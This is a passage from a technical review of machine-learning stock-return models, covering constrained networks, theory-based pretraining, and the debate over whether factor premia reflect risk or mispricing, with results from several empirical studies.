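| 3 | 11.39% | 11.26% | 0.168% | 0.203% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 11.29% | 11.32% | 0.188% | 0.214% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The table suggests that the curves did not harm accuracy, which is a weaker result than Wang and Singh's claim that their model is superior in both accuracy and interpretability. The ordinary autoencoder had a higher total R² with one and three factors, and most of the other differences are tiny.

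The gain in interpretability is smaller than the design suggests. The curves worked best on condensed inputs, so Wang and Singh placed a linear layer before them to mix all the characteristics. Each curve therefore shows the effect of a mixture, such as 0.4 × size − 0.7 × momentum + …, rather than of a single characteristic. Without the mixing layer, a single layer of curves would be fully readable but couldn't represent interactions. The spline model in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study has the same limitation.

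### Forecasts that pass through analysts' opinions

Kim and colleagues place a layer with nine named units in the middle of a network. Each unit stands for a measure of what stock analysts collectively think of a company, such as their average earnings forecast, how much their forecasts differ, and recent changes in their recommendations. The model has two steps:

Ĉ = f(characteristics, economy) and forecast return = a + θ·Ĉ

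Here Ĉ lists the nine predicted opinions, f is a neural network, and θ has one coefficient for each opinion. The inputs are 114 company characteristics and a summary of 123 economic series, with no analyst data among them. Training minimises

return error + λ·(sum of the nine consensus errors)

If λ is zero, the nine units are ordinary hidden neurons with no particular meaning. A larger λ pushes them closer to analysts' opinions.

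The data covered 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023, and the named layer improved the model's forecasts of returns over the following year. Raising λ from zero (the unrestricted network) to 0.3 increased the out-of-sample R² from 7.63% to 10.46%, and the Sharpe ratio of a value-weighted long-short portfolio from 1.10 to 1.44. At λ = 1, R² fell to 9.37%, still above the unrestricted network's.

A reader can now see how much each of the nine units contributes to a forecast. For example, a forecast might be high mainly because the predicted earnings forecast is high. The reader still can't see how the characteristics produced that prediction, because the first step remains an ordinary network.

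The layer supplies the final formula's only inputs, but it can still carry information that has nothing to do with analysts. Suppose a unit starts at the best possible prediction of an opinion. Shifting it by 0.1, in a way that depends on the characteristics, adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared consensus error. If the unit's coefficient in θ is 10, the same shift moves the return forecast by a full unit. Whenever such shifts improve the return forecasts, training will make some use of them, and a unit named "earnings forecast" will then also contain other predictors of returns.

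Some of the units only loosely match the actual opinions they are named after. At λ = 1, the units explained 71% of the variation in analysts' earnings forecasts but only 24% on average across the nine measures. The unit for changes in recommendations had a negative R², so it tracked those changes less accurately than a constant prediction of zero would have. At λ = 0.1, the average across the nine measures was 7%.

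A low R² doesn't prove that other information has leaked into the layer, because analysts also know things that aren't in the inputs. When Kim and colleagues trained the network only to predict opinions, it still explained no more than 30% of the variation in them. A more direct test would be to freeze that version of the layer, fit the final linear formula to it and compare its return forecasts with the original model's. Any accuracy lost would have come from something other than predicted opinions.

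The spanning results suggest the same. Standard factor models explained portfolios sorted on several of the individual units fairly well, including those for analyst optimism and forecast earnings. They failed to explain portfolios sorted on the full return forecast, and did worse as λ increased. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the layer uncovers priced information that the standard models miss. But if so, that information lies mostly in how the units combine, which is where the names of individual units help least with interpretation.

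The theory behind the design assumes that analysts' opinions summarize everything the market knows. Analysts are too optimistic on average, so the theory is at least partly wrong. Joint training reduces the effect of this error by letting the units depart from analysts' real opinions, but this makes the units' names less accurate. The fall in R² beyond λ = 0.3 suggests that tying the model more closely to its labels eventually makes the forecasts worse.

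### Keeping the known factors

Another option is to leave the familiar factors in the model and let a network add to them. Kim and Song (2026), in *Vector-Quantized Discrete Latent Factors Meet Financial Priors*, do this in a model called PRISM-VQ. Its forecast for stock i is

forecast = α_i + β_i·f + b_i·g_i

Here f contains the recent returns of 13 known factors, including value, size and momentum. To compute g_i, the network assigns each stock to the nearest of 512 learned prototypes, or codes, so stocks with the same code have the same g_i. A second network calculates α_i and the loadings from each stock's recent trading data and its code.

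Kim and Song tested the model on large Chinese stocks (the CSI 300 index) and large US stocks (the S&P 500) from 2022 to 2024. The table shows the average daily correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of stocks by return over the next several days.

| Model | CSI 300 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM-VQ | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| Without the known factors | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| Without the learned codes | 0.047 | −0.002 |
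| Conditional autoencoder | 0.044 | 0.006 |

Removing the known factors reduced accuracy by 15% in China and 78% in the US. After trading costs, portfolios of the 30 or so highest-ranked stocks had Sharpe ratios of 1.57 and 0.67, compared with 1.04 and 0.40 for the conditional autoencoder. The known factors clearly helped this network, especially in the US, where the signal left without them was very weak.

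The formula looks like a traditional factor model with an extra term, but its loadings mean something different. Because f is the factors' return over the previous 20 trading days, not over the period being forecast, β_i is the weight on past factor returns in the forecast. A large "value loading" means the model predicts that the stock will do well after value stocks have done well, whether or not the stock moves with them.

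The division between the known and learned parts isn't unique either. If value has returned 2% over the past 20 days, raising a stock's value loading by 0.5 and lowering its α by one percentage point leaves the forecast unchanged. Training depends only on the total forecast, so it doesn't ensure that the known part contains everything the known factors could explain.

Naming the codes has proved difficult. Kim and Song correlated the returns associated with individual codes with the 13 known factors, and the strongest correlations were only about 0.12. They conclude that the codes capture combinations of factors and describe one code as having a "quality-growth" profile. But 512 codes and 13 factors form 6,656 pairs, and over three years of daily data, chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.12 in at least one of them. Stocks also rarely keep the same code. The monthly persistence rate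 was 7.4% in the US and 4.9% in China, above the 1% benchmark for random assignment but too low for a code to describe a lasting type of company.

### Training on data that a theory generates

The restrictions discussed so far limit a model's form directly. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, instead use a theory to generate artificial data, train a network on it, and then continue training on real observations. They test the method on options, not stocks.

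The theory is the Black–Scholes formula, which calculates an option's price from the stock price, strike, time to expiry, interest rate, dividends and volatility. It falsely assumes that volatility never changes. The formula can generate unlimited noise-free examples, so a network can learn it very accurately. *Deep surrogates for finance* (Chen, Didisheim and Scheidegger, 2026) shows that networks can also closely reproduce much more complicated option models. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues train the network on market prices in very small steps and stop early, so that it doesn't move far from the theory without good reason.

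An example with one coefficient shows how stopping early combines theory and data. Suppose the true value is 1.5, the theory implies 1.0, and the noisy data alone would give 2.0. Each training step closes 5% of the remaining gap to 2.0. After 20 steps, 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the original gap remains:

| Starting point | Coefficient after 20 steps | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, 1.0 | 2.0 − 0.36 × 1.0 = 1.64 | 0.14 |
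| No theory, 0 | 2.0 − 0.36 × 2.0 = 1.28 | 0.22 |
| Badly wrong theory, −1.0 | 2.0 − 0.36 × 3.0 = 0.92 | 0.58 |

An imperfect theory helps here because training starts closer to the truth. But a bad enough theory makes the network perform worse than it would with no theory, which is known as negative transfer.

Using data from 2001 to early 2023, Chen and colleagues repeatedly trained the network on three months of option prices and tested it on the next three. They measured errors in implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula would give the option's price. The network's typical error was 32.4% as large as that of an identical network without pretraining, and 9.3% as large as that of the Heston model, which extends Black–Scholes by letting volatility change at random. Pretraining helped most when markets were volatile and when the new options were unlike those in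 the training data.

Training the ordinary network on all past prices, instead of the latest three months, cut its error to 62% of the original, but this was still almost twice the pretrained network's error. Training on the simulated and real prices together didn't help. A penalty for departing from the Black–Scholes formula was also less effective than pretraining, even when its strength was carefully chosen. The penalty pulls the network towards a partly false formula throughout training, whereas pretraining only sets the network's starting point.

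Pretraining doesn't make the network readable, because its more than 7,800 weights have no economic meaning and, after fine-tuning, the theory no longer fully describes its prices. But readers can compare those prices with the formula's, and where the two differ systematically, the theory is probably missing something. Chen and colleagues suggest adding inputs that the theory omits, such as trading volume, and using importance scores to see which matter. They also propose judging theories by how much they help a network learn, since a theory that fits poorly on its own might still be a good starting point. *Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data* is more sceptical, warning that fine-tuning can erase what a network learned from the theory and that pretraining can require too much computation.

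In principle, researchers could apply the method to stocks by using a structural model of companies' investment decisions to simulate characteristics and returns. The gains would probably be smaller, because Black–Scholes gets close to most option prices using a few observable inputs, while no theory of stock returns is nearly as accurate. The rival theories of the value premium would also produce different simulated data, so a researcher would have to choose between them or compare the results.

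Niu and colleagues' method, structural fine-tuning, doesn't need a complete theory. It starts with a model trained on historical data and updates it on a small new sample, allowing only updates that satisfy a list of economic restrictions. They tested it on a simulated credit-card lender, again not on stocks. In the simulation, a new programme pays some borrowers' medical bills, and the lender uses data on 1,000 borrowers to learn how default risk has changed. One restriction keeps predicted risk at its historical level for borrowers who aren't eligible. Another makes predicted risk for borrowers who receive payments depend almost entirely on their past risk and cash flow.

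Retraining the whole network without restrictions gave a typical error of 8.9 percentage points in predicted risk, worse than the 8.2 points from leaving the old model unchanged. With all seven restrictions, the error fell to 5.5 points. Across three ways of updating the network, the restrictions cut the error by 28% to 39%, but cut the lender's losses from poor decisions by only 3% to 10% of the profit lost. The cash-flow restriction accounted for most of the improvement, and two of the seven had no effect.

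These restrictions are easy to interpret because each expresses a specific claim about borrowers. The test was favourable because Niu and colleagues wrote the simulation and knew which claims held in it. An investor updating a stock model after a change in the market would have to choose restrictions without knowing which still held.

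## Does a factor that prices returns measure risk or mispricing?

Restricting a model's form can show what a factor contains, but not why it earns a premium. Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018) argue in *Interpreting Factor Models* that pricing tests do not justify two conclusions researchers have often drawn from them. The first is that investors are being paid for risk if loadings on common factors account for average returns. The second is that investors make mistakes if characteristics forecast returns beyond the loadings.

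### The argument step by step

Kozak and colleagues use "sentiment" for anything that pushes prices away from value, including distorted beliefs and urgent needs to buy or sell. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some investors, called arbitrageurs, trade against mispricing. Even a fairly small number of them will remove any strategy with an extremely high Sharpe ratio.
2. A few common movements dominate stock returns, so a diversified portfolio that avoids these movements has very little risk.
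3. If sentiment gave such a portfolio even a modest average return, its Sharpe ratio would be extremely high, and arbitrageurs would trade the return away.
4. A portfolio exposed to the common movements stays risky however many stocks it holds. Arbitrageurs are reluctant to bet heavily on it, so mispricing of this kind can survive.
5. The differences in average returns that survive therefore line up with loadings on a few common factors, and those factors price stocks.

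None of these steps depends on whether investors are rational. The economist John Cochrane argued that behavioural theories explain odd average returns but not why momentum stocks rise and fall together. Kozak and colleagues answer that if these stocks didn't move together, arbitrageurs would have eliminated the momentum premium.

If the argument about arbitrageurs is right, a researcher should be able to find good pricing factors without looking at average returns. Kozak and colleagues report that a few principal components, which depend only on how returns move together, explain average returns on portfolios sorted by well-known predictors about as well as popular hand-built models do. Kelly and colleagues, who developed IPCA, object that this works for those portfolios but fails for other assets, including individual stocks. But their objection is to fixed loadings, so it doesn't weaken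 the argument about arbitrageurs, and IPCA's own success with a handful of factors is consistent with that argument.

### A market where sentiment creates the factor

Suppose a market has 100 "green" companies and 100 "brown" ones, and the interest rate is zero. Each share will pay $100 on average. Changes in technology move all the green payoffs one way and all the brown payoffs the other way by the same amount, with a standard deviation of $10. Each company's payoff also varies independently, also with a standard deviation of $10. Someone who owns every stock bears almost no risk, so if all investors were rational, every share would cost about $100 and none would earn a premium.

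Now add investors who love green companies and short brown shares to buy more green ones. Arbitrageurs have to take the other side. Suppose they demand an expected profit equal to 1% of the variance for a position of this size. The profit from buying a brown share and selling a green one has a standard deviation of about $20, so the variance is about 400 and the required profit is about $4. Brown shares therefore cost $98 and green shares $102.

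Let f be the profit on a brown-minus-green pair. Apart from stock-specific luck, a brown share gains 0.5·f and a green share gains −0.5·f. Because f averages $4, these loadings fully explain the average gains of $2 and −$2. The factor therefore prices every stock with no alpha, even though sentiment created the whole premium.

Suppose the same investors are just as fond of companies with short names, half of which are green and half brown. Selling the 100 short-named companies and buying the 100 long-named ones then has no exposure to technology. Company-specific gains and losses mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of $1.41 per pair and a variance of 2. The same demand now moves the price gap by only two cents. If the gap were $4, the trade would have a single-period Sharpe ratio of 2.8, and arbitrageurs would rush to make it.

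The arbitrageurs in this market earn a premium for bearing risk, but they bear it only because other investors' enthusiasm led them to take the position. The same premium can therefore be accurately described both as compensation for risk and as a result of mispricing.

Mispricing can also cause factor loadings. Cho (2018), in *Turning Alphas into Betas*, models arbitrageurs whose capital moves with a common factor. When they lose money, they have to cut their positions, so the stocks they own fall and those they have shorted rise. Stocks that had nothing in common except being mispriced then acquire loadings on the factor. Cho finds that this mechanism explains a substantial part of the differences in loadings among well-known anomaly portfolios.

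### What a zero intercept establishes

If IPCA were applied to the green-and-brown market, brownness would forecast returns by standing in for a factor loading, and the intercept would be zero. Kelly and colleagues would read this as compensation for risk. A conditional autoencoder would give the same result, as would a Fama-French-style factor built by sorting companies on brownness.

Kelly and colleagues point out that their test is broader than the usual one. Instead of asking whether some chosen factors explain an anomaly, it asks whether any set of common factors can. That makes it easier to pass. Kozak and Nagel, in *When Do Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing Factors Span the Stochastic Discount Factor?*, show how much easier. Suppose that expected returns are linear in characteristics, so E[r] = X·δ, where X has a row for each stock and a column for each characteristic. Let Σ be the covariance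 matrix of returns, and build one factor per characteristic:

f = (X′Σ⁻¹X)⁻¹·X′Σ⁻¹·r

These are the slopes from a regression of the month's returns on characteristics, weighted to allow for the way stocks move together. Working out the loadings gives

β = Cov(r, f)·Var(f)⁻¹ = X and E[f] = δ

so β·E[f] = X·δ, which is the expected return. Every alpha is zero, and every loading equals the characteristic it came from, for any covariance matrix and any cause of the premium. With as many factors as characteristics, a zero intercept is guaranteed.

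IPCA's empirical finding is therefore that it needs only a few factors. But Kozak and colleagues also predict few factors in a market where arbitrageurs trade alongside sentiment-driven investors, so the small number can't show that the premium is a reward for risk.

### The dispute over characteristics and loadings

Daniel and Titman sorted companies on size and book-to-market, and then on their factor loadings within each group, to find stocks whose loadings did not match their characteristics. In US data from 1973 to 1993, average returns followed the characteristics. Fama and French replied that 20 years is a short period. From 1929 to 1997, returns followed the loadings, and the earlier result appeared specific to its sample. Daniel and Titman then repeated their test on Japanese stocks from 1975 to 1997 and rejected the factor model but not the characteristic model.

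Tests on individual stocks have tended to favour characteristics over factor loadings. Noise in estimated loadings makes them look less useful than they are. Chordia, Goyal and Shanken (2015) corrected for this in *Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing with Individual Stocks*, using returns from 1963 to 2013. They found some evidence that loadings on the profitability and investment factors earned premia, but no reliable evidence for loadings on value or momentum. Characteristics explained much more of the differences in expected returns than all six loadings together.

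Showing that loadings, rather than characteristics, explain expected returns would not show that pricing is rational, although both sides assumed it would. In the green-and-brown market, enthusiasts would shun a brown company whose business doesn't depend on technology, as they shun the others, but arbitrageurs could buy it at little risk, so its price would return to about $100. Its expected return would follow its loading, not its colour, even though every premium in that market comes from sentiment.

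Finding that characteristics explain returns better would be more informative, but it would be evidence against effective arbitrage, not specifically against investor rationality. Kozak and colleagues note that searching a sample always turns up some return unrelated to the main factors, sometimes a statistically significant one. To test whether such returns persist, they split the data in two, extracted principal components from one half and applied the same portfolio weights to the other. Components beyond the first few raised the Sharpe ratio considerably in the half used to extract them but added little in the other.

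### What do very high Sharpe ratios imply?

The whole argument assumes that arbitrageurs remove very high Sharpe ratios. When discussing how to apply his arbitrage pricing theory, Ross suggested that an arbitrage portfolio's squared Sharpe ratio should be at most twice the market's squared Sharpe ratio. The market's Sharpe ratio was 0.47 from 1973 to 2021, so the limit on the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is about 0.66. In the 2018 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues report an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.3 for the best mix of the five Fama–French factors and 2.6 for four IPCA factors. The transformer in the fifth section reached 4.57. These portfolios aren't all pure arbitrage portfolios in Ross's sense, but their Sharpe ratios are too far above the limit for that to matter much.

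In the large random-feature model, components that explain little of the variation in returns still earned a lot relative to their risk. This is hard to reconcile with a different step in Kozak and colleagues' reasoning, which implies that arbitrageurs should have eliminated those returns first. Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018) later turned their reasoning into an estimation method in *Shrinking the Cross Section*, which builds an SDF from many predictors while shrinking the contribution of low-variance components. The method performed robustly on new data, which indirectly supports the premise that such components earn little. But because the method assumes this premise, it is not the best test of it.

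One way to rescue the premise is to ask what arbitrageurs could have known. Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, distinguish the Sharpe ratio available to someone who knows every stock's alpha from the one available to someone who has to estimate the alphas from past returns. The difference can be enormous. Suppose 1,000 stocks each have an alpha of either 0.3% or −0.3% a month, and independent residuals with a standard deviation of 10%. An investor who knew the alphas could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of

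√1,000 × (0.3/10) × √12 = 3.3

With five years of data, a typical alpha has a t-statistic of only 0.23. An investor who weights each stock by its estimated alpha gets a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7, because the weights mostly reflect estimation noise.

Da and colleagues find a similar gap in US stock returns from 1965 to 2020. They treat 16 characteristics and 11 industry indicators as factor exposures and estimate alphas in five-year windows from the returns these exposures don't explain. Only 7.6% of the alphas had a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value, compared with the roughly 5% that chance would produce. The best strategy an arbitrageur could have followed had a Sharpe ratio below 0.7, very near Ross's limit. If the arbitrageur had known the alphas perfectly, the average Sharpe ratio would have been above 4.8.

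This does not explain the machine-learning results, because Da and colleagues count any return earned by the 16 characteristics as a factor premium, and IPCA and the transformer get most of their Sharpe ratio from characteristics. Those models also used only past returns at each date, so an arbitrageur with the same software and list of characteristics could in principle have built the portfolios. But nobody in 1975 had either, and the reported figures leave out trading costs.

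These explanations keep the premise but weaken the conclusion, because a mispricing that arbitrageurs can't see or can't afford to trade on can survive without lining up with any common factor. The argument then holds for large, liquid companies and visible patterns, but only loosely for the small stocks where the machine-learning models earn the most. High Sharpe ratios don't favour the risk explanation either, since it has just as much trouble accounting for them.

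### Profits in stocks that are hard to arbitrage

If mispricing survives in stocks that are difficult to arbitrage, profits should be concentrated in those stocks. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker tested this in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2019; published in *Management Science* in 2023) by removing such stocks. Among other models, they tested the three-layer forecasting network of Gu, Kelly and Xiu on data from 1987–2017. One test excluded microcaps, the smallest companies. Another kept only companies with a Standard & Poor's credit rating, and a third also excluded rated companies from a year before a downgrade until a year after it.

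The table, based on Avramov, Cheng and Metzker's *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, gives monthly returns on equally weighted portfolios that buy the top tenth of stocks and sell the bottom tenth. The alphas are relative to the five Fama–French factors and momentum. The last column averages 94 portfolios, each sorted on one characteristic.

| Stocks included | Network, return | Network, alpha | Ordinary regression, return | Single characteristics, return |
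|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% | 1.22% | 0.37% |
| Without microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% | 0.47% | 0.23% |
| Rated companies | 1.37% | 0.65% | 0.44% | 0.30% |
| Rated, no downgrades | 0.67% | −0.03% | 0.51% | 0.12% |

Excluding microcaps halved the network's return and removed most of its alpha. CUHK Business School's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks*, an article about an earlier version of the study, gives declines of 62%, 68% and 80% for the three exclusions. Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023) describes the proportional loss as similar for traditional and machine-learning strategies, and in the table the ordinary regression loses more than the network when microcaps are excluded. Any conclusion about learned models drawn from the concentration in hard-to-trade stocks therefore applies to hand-built models as well.

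The downgrade test is less convincing than the other two because it uses hindsight. To avoid a company a year before its downgrade, an investor would have to know the downgrade was coming. Dropping these companies removes many stocks that were about to fall, along with the profits from selling them short. Among rated companies, dropping them raises the average monthly return on the bottom tenth from 0.06% to 1.10%, but raises the return on the top tenth only from 1.43% to 1.77%.

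Excluding microcaps reduced returns less for IPCA, which can forecast returns only through loadings, than for the network. The monthly return on IPCA's value-weighted long-short portfolio fell from 0.95% to 0.90%, while the network's fell from 1.58% to 1.04%. Kozak and colleagues would expect this, since premia attached to common movements should persist among stocks that are easy to trade. However, the result depends on how the portfolio is built. In another long-short strategy based on IPCA forecasts, excluding microcaps cut the monthly return from 1.95% to 1.07%.

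Avramov and colleagues also tested whether the profits depended on market conditions. After months of above-median market volatility, the network's return beyond the six known factors was about one percentage point higher (t-statistic 1.9), or 1.6 points higher when they measured volatility from option prices (t-statistic 3.3). Investor sentiment made no significant difference. For the SDF network of Chen, Pelger and Zhu, the return was 1.6 points higher in illiquid markets (t-statistic 2.2). None of these conditions mattered significantly for IPCA or the autoencoder in the basic regressions. Higher profits in volatile markets are consistent with mispricing that persists because arbitrageurs pull back when trading gets riskier, but they are also consistent with a risk premium, which should rise with risk.

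Critics of the limits-to-arbitrage explanation focus on tiny companies. *The Limits of the Market-wide Limits of Arbitrage*, a study of 100 anomalies, reviews several tests that found little support for the explanation after controlling for small stocks. Differences between tiny companies and the rest may just as easily reflect data errors or unusual risks as constraints on arbitrageurs.

### Trading costs and liquid stocks

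Nechvátalová (2025), in *Autoencoder asset pricing models and economic restrictions*, ran a similar test on the conditional autoencoder. The autoencoder has no alpha, so the test shows what happens to premia that a model attributes entirely to factor exposure. She used three factors and three data sets: the original US data with 94 characteristics, US data with 153 characteristics, and data for 23 developed countries with the same 153. The US tests cover 1987–2018 and the international tests cover 1995–2018.

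Her liquid sample excludes the smallest companies, which together make up 5% of total market value, and the least-traded companies, which together make up 5% of trading volume. In the original US data, this leaves about 1,200 of 6,900 companies in an average month and cuts the average estimated trading cost from 2.75% to 0.66%. The table shows equally weighted long-short portfolios, with the model trained and tested on the same group of stocks.

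| Data | Stocks | Monthly return before costs | After costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 94 characteristics | All | 3.49% | −2.12% | 2.22 | −1.34 |
| US, 94 characteristics | Liquid | 0.82% | 0.49% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| US, 153 characteristics | All | 4.37% | −0.74% | 2.46 | −0.44 |
| US, 153 characteristics | Liquid | 1.29% | 0.70% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| International | All | 4.83% | −1.90% | 4.26 | −1.76 |
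| International | Liquid | 1.57% | 0.89% | 1.27 | 0.73 |

The Sharpe ratio of 4.26 would be close to an arbitrage if anyone could earn it, but trading costs turn it into a heavy loss. This model's results are therefore consistent with the premise about arbitrageurs. Value weighting reduced the losses, and the strategy using all stocks stayed slightly profitable in the two larger data sets. A careful trader might also pay less than these estimates, because the portfolios replaced well over half their holdings each month with no attempt to limit trading costs, and some missing costs were set at 5%.

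The results are harder to explain as a pure risk premium. If investors were paid for exposure to the autoencoder's factors, they could get the same exposure more cheaply through liquid stocks, and each unit of exposure should earn the same return in any stock. The original US model explained 26% of the variation in returns for liquid stocks and 13% for all stocks, so the common movements were easier to see among liquid companies. Yet the model trained on all stocks earned 1.28% a month on liquid stocks, about a third of what it earned on the full sample. Part of the difference could come from a narrower range of loadings among liquid stocks. Comparing the return per unit of loading in the two groups would test this, but Nechvátalová doesn't report that comparison.

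A long-only portfolio of the liquid stocks with the highest forecasts did better. In the original US data, its Sharpe ratio after costs was 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the S&P 500. Most of that return comes from simply owning stocks, so it provides little evidence about the premium on the learned factors.

### The economy and investors' expectations

A risk premium should come with losses in bad times. The large random-feature model did well by that standard, since its returns tended to precede changes in the economy. The strategies Avramov and colleagues tested look more like insurance. CUHK Business School reports that during major downturns, including the 1987 crash and the financial crisis, the best machine-learning method earned 3.56% a month excluding microcaps, while the market lost 6.91%. Picking the best of several methods inflates the figure, but a strategy that gains in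 crashes should command a low premium.

Fama and French had suggested that the relevant risk might lie in the fortunes of industries, which wouldn't show up in the aggregate economy. A premium for industry risk should show up mainly between industries, although companies in the same industry can differ in their exposure to its troubles. Avramov and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether such a premium could explain the learned factors. The IPCA strategy earned 1.95% a month, of which 1.61 points came from choosing among companies in the same industry and only 0.34 from choosing among industries. For the autoencoder, the split was 1.47 and 0.19.

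A factor clearly linked to the economy could still reflect sentiment, because optimism also rises and falls with the business cycle. A more direct test is to look for errors in investors' expectations. Suppose investors expect profits to grow by 5% at the companies a model buys and 15% at those it sells, and profits in both groups then grow by 10%. Repeated surprises of that kind would point to mistaken expectations, whereas a pure risk premium requires no surprise.

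In *Mispricing Factors*, Stambaugh and Yuan split 11 anomalies into two clusters whose returns move together, averaged companies' rankings within each cluster, and built a factor from each average. Together with a market and a size factor, these two factors priced a large set of anomalies better than well-known four- and five-factor models. High investor sentiment predicted the two factors' returns, mainly through the stocks sold short. Risk theories don't obviously explain this asymmetry, but it makes sense if overpricing lasts longer than underpricing because selling short is harder than buying. The evidence isn't conclusive, because sentiment measures may partly track investors' willingness to bear risk. But it shows that factors designed to capture mispricing can pass the same pricing tests as factors described as risks.

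### Decay after publication

Publication of a premium is close to an experiment for researchers, because arbitrageurs learn where to trade. A premium for a known risk should last, and one that appeared in the data by chance should vanish. If the premium comes from mispricing, how far it shrinks depends on how risky it is to trade against. In the green-and-brown market, doubling the number of arbitrageurs would cut the $4 gap only to $2, because each of them still needs to be paid for the technology risk.

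The average published predictor has kept about half of its return. Twice as many arbitrageurs would produce this decline, but so would luck if it accounted for half of the original return. As the first section described, predictors with a risk explanation have lasted no better than the rest.

Machine-learning strategies combine published predictors, so historical tests include returns from before anyone knew of those predictors. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov adjusted for this, for trading costs and for the greater liquidity of recent markets. The three adjustments together cut performance by about 57% on average, but the more sophisticated strategies stayed profitable, especially those using LSTM networks.

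A sharper test would compare how fast different kinds of return decay after publication. If Kozak and colleagues are right, returns unrelated to common movements should disappear soon, while those tied to large factors should last. Da and colleagues provide part of this comparison. They extracted latent factors from 1,273 portfolios sorted on characteristics and 49 industry portfolios, and found that the remaining alphas were few and weak. They were even fewer and weaker when each portfolio entered the data only after its characteristic had been published. This fits the prediction for returns outside the common factors, but the same pattern would appear if the original findings were due to luck.
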